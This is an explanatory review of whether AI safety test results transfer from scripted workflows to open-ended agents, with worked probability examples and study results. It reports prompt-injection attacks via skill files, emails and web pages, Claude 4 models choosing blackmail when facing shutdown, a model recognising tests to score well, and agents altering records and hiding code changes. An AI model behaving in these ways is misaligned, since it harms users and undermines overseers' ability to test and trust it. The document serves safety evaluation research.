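# Do safety evaluations of scripted workflows transfer to open-ended agents built on the same model?

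## Scripted workflows, open-ended agents and what it means for a safety result to transfer

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text. By itself, it only produces text in reply to text. To make a product, developers wrap the model in a scaffold, made up of the prompts, code, memory and tools that supply its input and act on its output. A tool is a function that the surrounding software can run, such as a database search or an email sender. A tool call is a structured output from the model that makes the software run a tool.

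The same model can run in very different scaffolds. A bank might use it to sort incoming letters into four piles, while a programmer might give it a code repository and leave it to work unattended. The model's developer will usually have tested it for safety beforehand, for instance by checking that it refuses to help with fraud. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), most published safety benchmarks test the bare model by giving it a prompt and scoring its response. How well that score predicts the model's safety for the bank or the programmer depends on what the scaffold changes, and one of the largest differences between scaffolds is whether the code or the model decides what happens next.

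### Who decides the next step

*Building effective agents*, a guide that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024, divides systems built on language models into workflows and agents. In workflows, "predefined code paths" connect the model and its tools. In agents, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The two differ in how the control flow is set, meaning the order in which steps run, including the branches, the loops and the rule for stopping. A programmer writes the control flow of a scripted workflow in advance, whereas the model in an open-ended agent determines it during the work.

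The code for an agent can be short. The model reads the task and makes a tool call. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of "agent" and compared Anthropic's wording with that of OpenAI, which describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". OpenAI's definition concerns how much the user has to do, so a script that processes invoices overnight in a fixed order could count as an agent under it, though not under Anthropic's. Anyone who compares "agent" results from two papers therefore has to check how each system worked.

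Anthropic's distinction is also unclear in places. In one pattern it classes as a workflow, a central model breaks a task into subtasks and hands them to other model calls. The code fixes the overall structure, but the model decides much of the plan. The *smolagents documentation*, Hugging Face's manual for its agent-building library, places systems on a continuous spectrum. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapts the documentation's levels into a five-step scale. The right-hand column below applies that scale to a shop that handles refund requests.

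| Level in Mitchell and colleagues | What the model controls | Example at a refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Rewrites a reply in a friendlier tone |
| Router | Which prepared branch runs | Sorts a request into one of three types |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Picks a search tool and fills in the order number |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | Investigates, pays and replies in an order it chooses |
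| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes a script that refunds every late delivery |

Planning freedom is the share of the control flow that the model decides, and it rises through the first four levels. The fifth level adds the ability to write and run new code, which lets the model do things nobody built a tool for. A single question put to a bare model belongs on the lowest level, so an ordinary chat benchmark is close to a scripted workflow with only one step.

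A scale of control flow also leaves out how much people are involved. An agent that plans every step can still stop for approval before each payment, and a rigid script can run all night unsupervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks systems by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Its running example keeps the model, tools, computer and request the same at all five levels and changes only how much the user takes part.

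### A refund desk, built twice

Suppose an online shop builds its refund desk as a scripted workflow. The code prompts the model to classify each message as damaged goods, a missing parcel or a change of mind. It then looks up the order, prompts the model to draft a reply of the matching type, and holds the draft until an employee approves it. The classification is the model's only decision that affects the control flow, so the system has three paths, and a tester can test all of them in a morning.

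Now the shop rebuilds the desk as an open-ended agent on the same model. The agent has eight tools: it can search orders, read past messages, read the refund policy, check a customer's identity, issue a refund, send an email, edit a customer record and close the case. It may take up to 12 steps. With eight choices at each step, the number of possible tool sequences of full length is

8^12 = 68,719,476,736,

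or about 69 billion. Runs that stop early bring the total to about 79 billion. A tester who tried one full-length sequence every second would need nearly 2,200 years. And this counts only the names of the tools, when the refund tool also needs an amount and a destination.

Nearly all of those sequences are nonsense, such as checking the same customer's identity 12 times, and a competent model would probably never produce them. The workflow can still behave badly with only three paths, because a drafted reply can go wrong in many ways, such as by containing a false promise or another customer's address. The count shows how far a tester can get by listing paths. In the workflow, someone can read the code and confirm that no reply goes out before an employee approves it. Whether the agent checks identity before it pays depends on what the model tends to do, which a tester can only sample, unless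 the designers write code that blocks the refund tool until the check has happened.

The two desks also differ in which actions they can take. A reachable action is one that the system can technically carry out, whether or not anyone has authorized it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar notion, the action space, which consists of an agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. If the refund tool accepts any amount, the agent can reach a payment of $5,000 even if shop policy caps refunds at $100. The model in the workflow cannot pay anyone, so comparing these two desks would mix up the effect of planning freedom with the effect of being able to move money.

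### What a safety evaluation measures

Safety evaluations measure several things. The oldest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Another is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its harmful aim. For agents, the attack is often a prompt injection, which is text placed in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it follow someone else's instructions. For example, a receipt that a customer uploads might contain an instruction to pay a different account. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection when the hostile text is in outside material that the system retrieves.

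Evaluators can also count broken rules. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, sketches a test for a refund agent that requires an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation message, and then checks the records to see whether the refund went through. Most of that test concerns good service, but the identity check and the payment limit could also be safety rules. The guide distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The safety concern is the opposite mismatch, in which an agent writes a refusal after it has already sent the money.

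People ultimately care about effects on the outside world, and these depend heavily on the scaffold. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a prompt injection that produces misleading text in a chat system but can run unauthorized code or leak data in an agent with tools. Harm can also occur without an attacker. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether agents leaked sensitive data during 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee.

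These measures define "safe" in different ways. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. An agent passed a malicious task only by refusing outright, and partial execution counted as failure. When the task was innocent but a file contained a hostile instruction, the agent had to ignore or reject that instruction, and refusing the whole task was a failure. When an innocent request was ambiguous, for example because two recipients had the same name, the agent could pass by asking the user. An agent that refused everything would have passed all the malicious tasks and failed the rest.

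Agents' mistakes also make safety results harder to interpret. In the same exercise, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, and the institutes noted that such failures made it hard to judge how safe the agents would be as they became more capable. A refund agent that tries to pay a fraudster but gets the date format wrong loses the shop no money, but a better model in the same scaffold might get the format right and complete the payment.

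The scaffold strongly influences all of this, so Anthropic's guide says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, and that the tested agent should work roughly as the deployed one does. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes behind the joint exercise, left agent evaluations out of a best-practice document, saying that the design of the scaffold and test environment raises additional questions of method.

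### When a result transfers

People who ask whether a safety result transfers from a workflow to an agent may mean any of three questions, and the answers can differ.

One test of transfer is whether the failure rate stays the same. This comparison needs a margin because two measured rates are almost never identical, and a small test may miss a real difference. Gringras set a margin of 2 percentage points in advance and checked whether each scaffold's effect fell within it. One scaffold lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically detectable but small enough to count as equivalent. A rate also needs a unit. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time, so a rate per run can be very different from a rate per customer who comes back every week.

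Someone choosing between models may only need their ranking to stay the same from workflow to agent. Suppose model A breaks a refund rule in 2% of cases in the workflow and model B in 4%, and that as agents they break it in 10% and 20%. A shop that chose A based on the workflow test would have chosen correctly, but an insurer that used the same test to estimate the shop's losses would have underestimated them by a factor of five. Rankings can also change without a move from workflow to agent. Gringras tested models for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic on multiple-choice questions, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic when the same questions were open-ended. Some of that reversal may come from the scoring, which used a different method for each format.

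Transfer also depends on whether the test could have revealed the failures that matter. The refund workflow has no payment tool, so 10,000 test runs will contain no unauthorized payments, whichever model is inside, and their absence is no evidence about the agent. A fixed order of steps can also hide failures. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, working on a test problem about booking a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test marked this as a failure, although in Anthropic's view the customer got a better solution. A model that only fills in a template has little chance to find loopholes, good or bad, so a test of the template would not show whether the model looks for them.

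A test can succeed on this last count even if its failure rate doesn't predict the agent's. For example, if the workflow's draft replies sometimes promise refunds that the policy forbids, the tester learns to watch for forbidden payments by the agent, but not how often the agent will make them.

### What else changes when a workflow becomes an agent

A company that turns a workflow into an agent seldom changes the control flow alone. At the refund desk, these things would probably all change in the same month:

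- planning freedom, since the model now picks the next step;
- tools, from one order lookup to eight functions;
- retrieved text, from an order record to old emails and attachments, some of them written by strangers;
- permissions, from drafting a reply to paying out money;
- task length, from two model calls to a dozen;
- memory, from a fresh start with each customer to notes that persist.

Human approval is often removed at the same time, because the change may be meant to save the employee's time. Kim and colleagues give an overlapping list of seven design dimensions that separates the workflow from the tools, memory, permitted actions, access to sensitive data, trustworthiness of the input and user interface. They call the dimensions conceptually independent but add that in real systems one can depend on another. Feng and colleagues apply similar caution in their proposal for certificates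 that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. A new tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to reapply.

If several things change at once, it is impossible to tell which change caused the result. Seah and colleagues report average pass rates of about 46% and 23% for their two agents, while an earlier exercise with conversational tasks produced rates as high as 99%. The two exercises also used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the gap cannot be attributed to agentic tasks alone. The institutes themselves treat the drop as no more than a hint about direction. Anthropic describes a similar problem in a capability test, where Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on the CORE-Bench benchmark after the company fixed errors in the test and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. The two scores alone do not show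 how much each change contributed.

Changing one factor at a time can also mislead. Adding hostile attachments to the refund workflow leads to no thefts, because the model has no way to pay. Adding the payment tool without the attachments also leads to no thefts, because nobody is attacking. An experimenter who then saw thefts in the full agent might blame its freedom to plan, when the combination of hostile text and a payment tool would have been enough. The experiment therefore has to vary the factors both separately and in combination. Six factors with two settings each make 64 versions of the system, which is one reason most experiments cover only a few.

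Gringras kept the comparison narrow by excluding retrieved documents and dynamic tool selection, so that hostile text or some other addition could not explain a drop in safety. However, each scaffold had its own internal prompts, so the measured effects are those of architecture and wording combined.

Planning freedom is also hard to isolate because a model that chooses its own steps chooses what to read too. If an experimenter gives the workflow and the agent identical documents, the comparison leaves out any harm that comes from the agent opening a bad web page. An engineer needs this comparison to learn whether fixing the order of steps would make the system safer with the reading material unchanged. A shop about to launch the agent needs a comparison that includes that harm, which means letting the agent choose what it reads.

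## Theoretical reasons for and against transfer

The scripted refund desk and the open-ended one run on the same model, so they share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. If training has given the model a strong tendency not to deceive customers, that tendency is somewhere in the weights, and there is no obvious reason it would vanish when a programmer replaces the script with a loop. On this view, a workflow test is an easy way to sample how the model tends to act in certain situations, and the agent has the same tendencies.

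Two systems that share a model's weights are guaranteed to give each response the same probability only when their inputs are also identical. An agent's input contains material that a workflow's may never include, such as a list of tools, the results of the model's own earlier actions and a goal to pursue for hours. The case for transfer therefore also assumes that training produced a tendency broad enough to cover both kinds of input. Research on alignment training, the part of training meant to make a model behave well, provides some evidence on whether it does.

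### How far alignment training carries over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in a simulated office. The model handled a company's email and learned that it was about to be shut down and that the employee in charge of the shutdown was having an affair. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat without tool calls. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this was enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for models that used tools. They think that when a model faces a situation its safety training doesn't cover, it falls back on what it learned in its initial training on general text, including science fiction in which AI systems behave badly. This explanation fits well with their finding that, in a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably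 more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though the weights were the same.

A chat test of Claude 4 would probably have predicted its behavior with tools poorly. But the difference between the two settings can't be attributed to the model's freedom to plan, because the office scenario also added tools, a strong goal and a threat to the model.

The attempts to reduce the misbehavior are more informative. The team first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI always behaved well. Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient data set consisted only of chats in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. It brought the rate close to zero, and near-copies of the tests needed about 28 times as much text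 to do as well. So a disposition that a model learns entirely in chat can carry over strongly to an agent.

Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehavior in broader, held-out automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. On the blackmail test alone, the two models would have looked about equally safe. Whether a good score transfers depends on how the model achieved it, which evaluators can't tell from the score alone.

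*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives another reason to distrust Sonnet 4.5's results. The model scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognizing them as tests. When researchers partly suppressed its internal signal that it was being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Workflow tests and agent tests may differ in how obviously artificial they are, and this alone could make measured misalignment higher in either one.

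Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes from experience at Anthropic that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Because these methods were the best from a search, and the failures already had public benchmarks, the results are evidence that training can generalize broadly, which is consistent with Lindsey's view that it often doesn't.

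Even full knowledge of a model's last stage of training would not settle whether evaluation results transfer. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behavior they had trained on beforehand. After progress on the blackmail scenarios, Anthropic researchers still found harmful conduct by agents in simulated deployments, including altered records and a hidden code change. Shared weights are a reason to expect some relation between the two systems' results, but only a weak reason to expect the same failure rate.

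### What a workflow test cannot register

Even if the model's dispositions carried over perfectly, a workflow test could fail to detect them if the workflow gives the model no way to take the unsafe action. The original refund workflow has no payment tool, so a careful model and a reckless one both finish the test with zero unauthorized payments, and a tester can't tell from this result which one the workflow uses.

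The result has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely whether or not the model is careful. A tester who was 70% confident beforehand that the model was careful should still be 70% confident after 10,000 clean runs. The runs are excellent evidence about the architecture, and the guarantee would hold even if the shop swapped in a different model. But the guarantee comes from code that the shop discards when it builds the agent.

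Most real workflows are less extreme and offer a few chances to do harm. For a rule that a model can break at most once per case,

violation rate = chance of an opportunity × chance that the model takes it.

Suppose the shop adds a payment step to one branch of its script, and 2% of cases reach it. A test of 300 cases then contains about six opportunities to break the payment rule. A model that breaks the rule a third of the time would have about a 9% chance of committing no violations in the test. If an agent built on the same model faced the same choice in every case, it would break the rule in a third of them. Experimenters can separate the effect of opportunity from the model's tendency to break the rule by varying the number of unsafe opportunities while keeping the model fixed.

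The argument assumes that the tester scores only completed actions and has correctly listed the actions the workflow can reach. Either assumption can fail. A tester could add a dummy payment tool that only logs requests, and would then learn something about the model. The list can also be too short. If the employee who approves drafts has stopped reading them, a draft that promises $5,000 may lead to a payment that the tester left off the list.

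Some dispositions also appear only in particular kinds of situations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes recent incidents with its agents partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that only sorts letters into three piles has little to pursue, so evaluating it may not reveal that willingness.

### From one decision to forty

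Now suppose that each of 300 tests gives the model a real chance to do harm, and it does none. If the true failure rate is p per decision, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. An agent that makes 40 such decisions in a run, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, fails at least once with probability

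1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33.

A test without a single failure is thus compatible with an agent that does something unsafe in one run out of three.

The 33% is an upper bound on the rate for a whole run, not an estimate of it. If the true rate is 0.01% per decision, the rate for a run of 40 decisions is 0.4%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 12,000 clean single-decision tests. The tester could instead observe 300 clean runs of the complete agent, which also contain 12,000 decisions. This would give the same bound without any assumption about how the decisions within a run affect one another.

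The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. It means that a failure at one step does not change the chance of failure at another, but an agent's decisions share a model, a customer and a growing record of what has already happened. If the true rate is 1% at every step, the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 1% to 40%, depending on how the failures are distributed across runs. It is 1% if they all fall in the same runs, for example because one rare type of letter causes the model to fail at every step, and 40% if no run contains more than one failure. Independence gives 33%, and clustering lowers that figure.

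The failure rate may not stay at 1%, however, because an agent that has made a mistake is in a situation that the tests never covered. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that misjudges how the parts of a program depend on each other. It makes incompatible changes to some modules, commits them and deploys them, and each step is reasonable given the one before. Memory can have the same effect over longer periods, since a false entry may influence every later decision that draws on it. If the failure rate starts at 1% and doubles after every ten decisions, the chance of at least one failure in 40 decisions rises to 79%.

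Other features of real runs lower this estimate. If only three of the 40 decisions could do harm, a 1% rate per decision gives about 3% for the run. An agent can also notice an error and undo it, which a script can do only if somebody wrote that step. Nobody can reliably forecast the agent's behavior from a per-decision result without knowing how many decisions could do harm and how the rate changes during a run.

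### When the workflow looks worse than the agent

The arguments so far suggest that a workflow test makes the agent look safer than it is, but it can also make the agent look more dangerous than it is. If a man writes to the shop to find out where his former partner now lives, a scripted system might split the job into finding her last order, extracting the delivery address and drafting a polite reply. Each stage receives an ordinary clerical task. An agent that reads the whole letter has a better chance of recognizing what the man wants.

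Suppose the model refuses the full request 90% of the time but refuses each of the workflow's three stages only 20% of the time. If the stages are independent, the workflow completes the request in 0.8^3, or about 51%, of cases, while the agent, which sees the full request, completes it in 10%. Using the workflow's result to estimate the agent's risk would overstate that risk about fivefold.

Some workflows deliberately limit what each model call receives. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which each call receives the chain of calls that led to it, but only short summaries of finished work elsewhere. This keeps the input short, which they argue helps models reason better. In their example of a code reviewer, a separate call checks each modified file, and ordinary code then merges and ranks the findings. Every call could miss a change that is dangerous only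 in combination with a change in another file, because no model examines the two together.

The argument holds only if the agent can see the full goal and the model acts on what it sees. A careful attacker won't state the goal. The agent may also lose track of it in a long run, because software that truncates or summarizes the history can drop a constraint from twenty steps earlier, as Qi and colleagues point out. Even a model that recognizes a problem may not refuse. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then argued that its goal was too important to give up.

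### Is it a mistake to let the model choose?

Qi and colleagues go further than any of these arguments and call it a category error to let a model choose the control flow. Loops, branches and the order of steps have to run exactly as specified, which programming languages already guarantee. A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so a model that decides what to do next is sampling the control flow as well. In their example, the task is to fetch and summarize eight web pages. A short loop in code visits each page once, but a model in charge of the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A stronger model makes these mistakes less often, but on their account no model is guaranteed to avoid them.

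If they are right, a workflow test cannot detect a class of failures, because the code performs the steps that an agent might skip. They add that when a model has to follow many rules at once, it tends to stop following procedural ones first, such as running a check before saving a change. Many safety rules are procedural, so a refund agent might stay polite throughout a run but skip the identity check.

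The claim depends on the task having a structure that someone can write down in advance, and Qi and colleagues exempt exploratory work that has none. It also assumes that the lack of a guarantee is the main problem, but few shops would object to a model that skips the identity check once in ten million cases, even though it offers no guarantee. Enforcing a branch in code also doesn't make the judgment behind it correct. In their design, a program may ask the model which stage should come next and branch on the answer, so the code will reliably send the case down the wrong path when the model's answer is wrong.

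Their evidence concerns capability, not safety. On three groups of tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which models operate a computer through its screen, their system completed 86.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in at most 15 steps. The public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps, but the two systems may differ in more than what controls the loop.

Su and colleagues claim that greater autonomy changes the structure of risk as well as its size. If only the size changed, a tester could hope to multiply the workflow's failure rate by a conversion factor, but no factor would account for kinds of failure that have no counterpart in the workflow. In their account, a simple scripted system misapplies a fixed plan, a more autonomous one builds a plan on corrupted subgoals, and at higher levels of autonomy an agent may find plans that evade its constraints.

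They set this out in a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and a rule for the probability that an action in one state leads to another. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can while it keeps its expected total cost within a limit d:

E[Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d.

Here C is the cost, or harm, of the action at time t, and γ is a factor that gives later costs less weight. If every reachable action has zero cost, the constraint holds whatever the model does. This is the formal version of the reachability argument. In Su and colleagues' scheme, tools enlarge the set of actions, memory enlarges the set of states, and planning changes the transitions from one state to the next.

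The last of these is debatable. Transitions normally describe how the world responds to an action, while planning belongs to the policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions. On the usual reading, a workflow and an agent with the same tools and memory face the same world, but the workflow's code rules out most policies. Freedom to plan would then add new sequences of actions but no new individual actions, so the structure of risk would change only where harm depends on the sequence, as when an agent pays before checking identity.

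The survey also introduces memory, multi-step planning and tool use together, at the third of its five levels of autonomy, so it can't show which of them changes the structure. In one of its examples, a customer service agent reviews its work after each conversation, learns that quick refunds end disputes, and begins to give refunds to people who shouldn't get them. This failure is new compared with a script that treats each customer afresh, but it comes from the agent's memory. A scripted workflow that saved notes on each case and fed them into later prompts could fail the same way.

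## Experiments that put the same tests through different scaffolds

There are theoretical reasons to expect a workflow and an agent to differ in safety, but measuring the size of the difference takes experiments that put the same test questions to the same model through several scaffolds. Gringras ran one of the largest, testing six models from six companies on 2,617 questions, each with no scaffold and with three different scaffolds. The October 2026 version of the paper analyses 60,112 of the 62,808 resulting answers. Most of those left out are 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from an older Gemini model instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

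Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The study departed from the plan in places. Gringras added a sixth model, and added the sycophancy test only after realizing that the original questions tested what models know about AI.

### What the models had to do

Three of the four tests are multiple choice. In BBQ, a test of social bias, each question is about people in a described situation. For about half of the questions, the description doesn't contain the answer, and the safe choice is "unknown". TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the sycophancy test, a user reveals a strong opinion and then asks for the model's. The fourth test combines two sets of requests, XSTest and OR-Bench. The model should refuse the 125 harmful requests and answer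 the 375 harmless ones, and another model judges its replies.

In the direct configuration, the model received the question and answered in a single call. The ReAct scaffold (short for "reasoning and acting") was a loop of up to five rounds in which the model wrote down a thought, chose an action and read the result. The model could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search that covered only the question. The loop continued only if the model called a tool, which happened in 3,517 of 14,441 recorded runs (24%). In the rest, the model answered in a single call, as in the direct configuration, but with a different prompt.

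The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic. One call answers the question, a second call to the same model checks the answer for bias, sycophancy, factual errors and other problems, and the first may then revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, one call splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a last call combines those answers into one.

Of these scaffolds, only ReAct lets the model choose the next step, and the model had few choices to make. The critic and map-reduce scaffolds are scripted workflows, although the model writes the sub-questions in map-reduce. The study therefore compares a single model call with two longer scripts and one very limited agent.

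### Small averages, large differences underneath

Pooled over all models and tests, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe. ReAct and the critic scaffold each scored 0.8 percentage points lower. Both counted as equivalent to direct answering because their 90% confidence intervals (−1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic) lay entirely within the 2-point margin. Map-reduce scored 7.3 points lower, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

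| Model | Direct (% safe) | ReAct (points) | Critic (points) | Map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (three tests) | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

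Among the five models with results on all four tests, Opus 4.6 ranks first in every configuration, so the direct test alone would have been enough to pick the safest of them. The order of the other four is less stable. Llama 4 is last on the direct test but second under map-reduce, about a point ahead of Mistral and GPT-5.2.

Some changes also cancel out in the averages. When a BBQ question contained the answer, the critic scaffold cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%, probably because the critic pushed models towards answering "unknown". Gains of 4.1 points on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on sycophancy offset most of the loss. The loss may not have much to do with safety, since BBQ counts both overcautious "unknown" answers and prejudiced answers as failures. On individual tests, only four of the 12 comparisons met the equivalence margin. ReAct met it on the three multiple-choice tests but not on the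 combined XSTest and OR-Bench test, the only one that involves refusing harmful requests.

Sycophancy under map-reduce is the most extreme case. The overall share of non-sycophantic answers barely changed, from 33.8% to 34.2%. But on the same questions, Opus 4.6's share fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average would not have predicted either model's change.

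Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions, some of which repeated the user's politics, values or stated opinions. When they did, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus repeated such details in its sub-questions for about half of the items and Llama for about a quarter. This fits the results, but Gringras did the analysis after seeing the data, and nobody has yet removed the details to see whether sycophancy falls.

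### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Much of the map-reduce drop seems to be an accidental effect of how the model splits multiple-choice questions. It writes sub-questions, for example one for the relevant facts in the passage and another for the answer, but almost never copies the answer options into them. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold and found option markers in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered sub-questions. The last call received the original question and its options again, and had to match answers to open-ended sub-questions with one of those options.

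To test this explanation, Gringras built a map-reduce variant that attached the answer options to every sub-question, and ran it on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the variant, which therefore recovered 91% of the loss. It recovered 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Gringras also instructed the model in this variant to take the options into account, so the recovery may not be due to the options alone.

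A small test with LangChain, a popular library for building agents, supports the same conclusion. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, the study's own map-reduce scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a LangChain version that also included the original question in every call lowered it by 4. Both scaffolds split the work and merge the results in a fixed order, so the order of steps can't explain a gap that large. The difference in what each call receives as input is a more likely explanation.

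The lost options matter because answer format has a large effect by itself. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 matched questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

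Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed scores on the safety tests by about 5 to 20 points, compared with 0.8 for ReAct. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a model judged the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could account for some of the difference. The drop on MMLU suggests the judge wasn't lenient on every test, but each test had its own grading instructions, so it could still have been lenient on the safety tests. The experiment also included a scaffold that gave the model the full question in each of three calls and then merged the answers. With this scaffold, the number of correct or safe answers stayed at 772 out of 1,100 in the multiple-choice format and went from 843 to 837 in the open-ended format.

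The wording of a scaffold's instructions also affects scores. Gringras ran four-call chains that differed only in their instructions. With neutral instructions, every model's BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of its direct-answer score. With instructions to review aggressively for bias, accuracy fell by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores by up to 18.7 points. If a workflow and an agent have different prompts, their scores could easily differ by this much even if the freedom to plan had no effect.

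Some of these figures have changed since the first release. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a summary of the earlier version, put the format gap on BBQ at 16.2 points, compared with 4.8 now. It also attributed the map-reduce result to format. The October version still reports the same 7.3-point drop, but says its comparisons can't show how much of it comes from format and how much from reasoning.

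### What a question-answering test leaves out

The ReAct result does not show that turning a model into an agent lowers its safety by only 0.8 points. None of the three tools could send, delete or pay for anything, so the worst possible outcome of any run was a bad answer. Fewer than 5% of the questions contained a harmful request. Gringras describes this version of ReAct as closer to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning than to a working agent with outside information.

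The result suggests that a few extra rounds of thinking would not make the refund desk's model much more biased or less truthful when it answers customers. It is almost no evidence of whether the agent would pay a fraudster.

Llama 4 refused 94.4% of the harmful requests when it received them directly, but 83.2% under map-reduce, a scripted scaffold. The drop is consistent with the idea that splitting a request hides its purpose, but this is a single result picked from six models.

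### The same attacks on three agent frameworks

In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored actions instead of answers. Their main scaffold was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and can read files, write emails, fetch web pages and run code. They built 120 cases in simulated workplaces from five fields, including finance, law and healthcare. In each case, the user gives the agent ordinary work over a conversation of up to 64 turns, during which the agent encounters a prompt injection in a "skill" file (a set of instructions it treats as office procedure), in an email or on a web page.

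An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action, for instance by putting a secret value into an email draft or overwriting a trusted configuration file. Wei and colleagues ran each case three times and took the majority outcome. They tested five models on OpenClaw, then tested the safest one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Nanobot, a lightweight agent with similar tools, and on NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox that restricts its access to files and the network.

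| Model and framework | Skill file | Email | Web page | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3, OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
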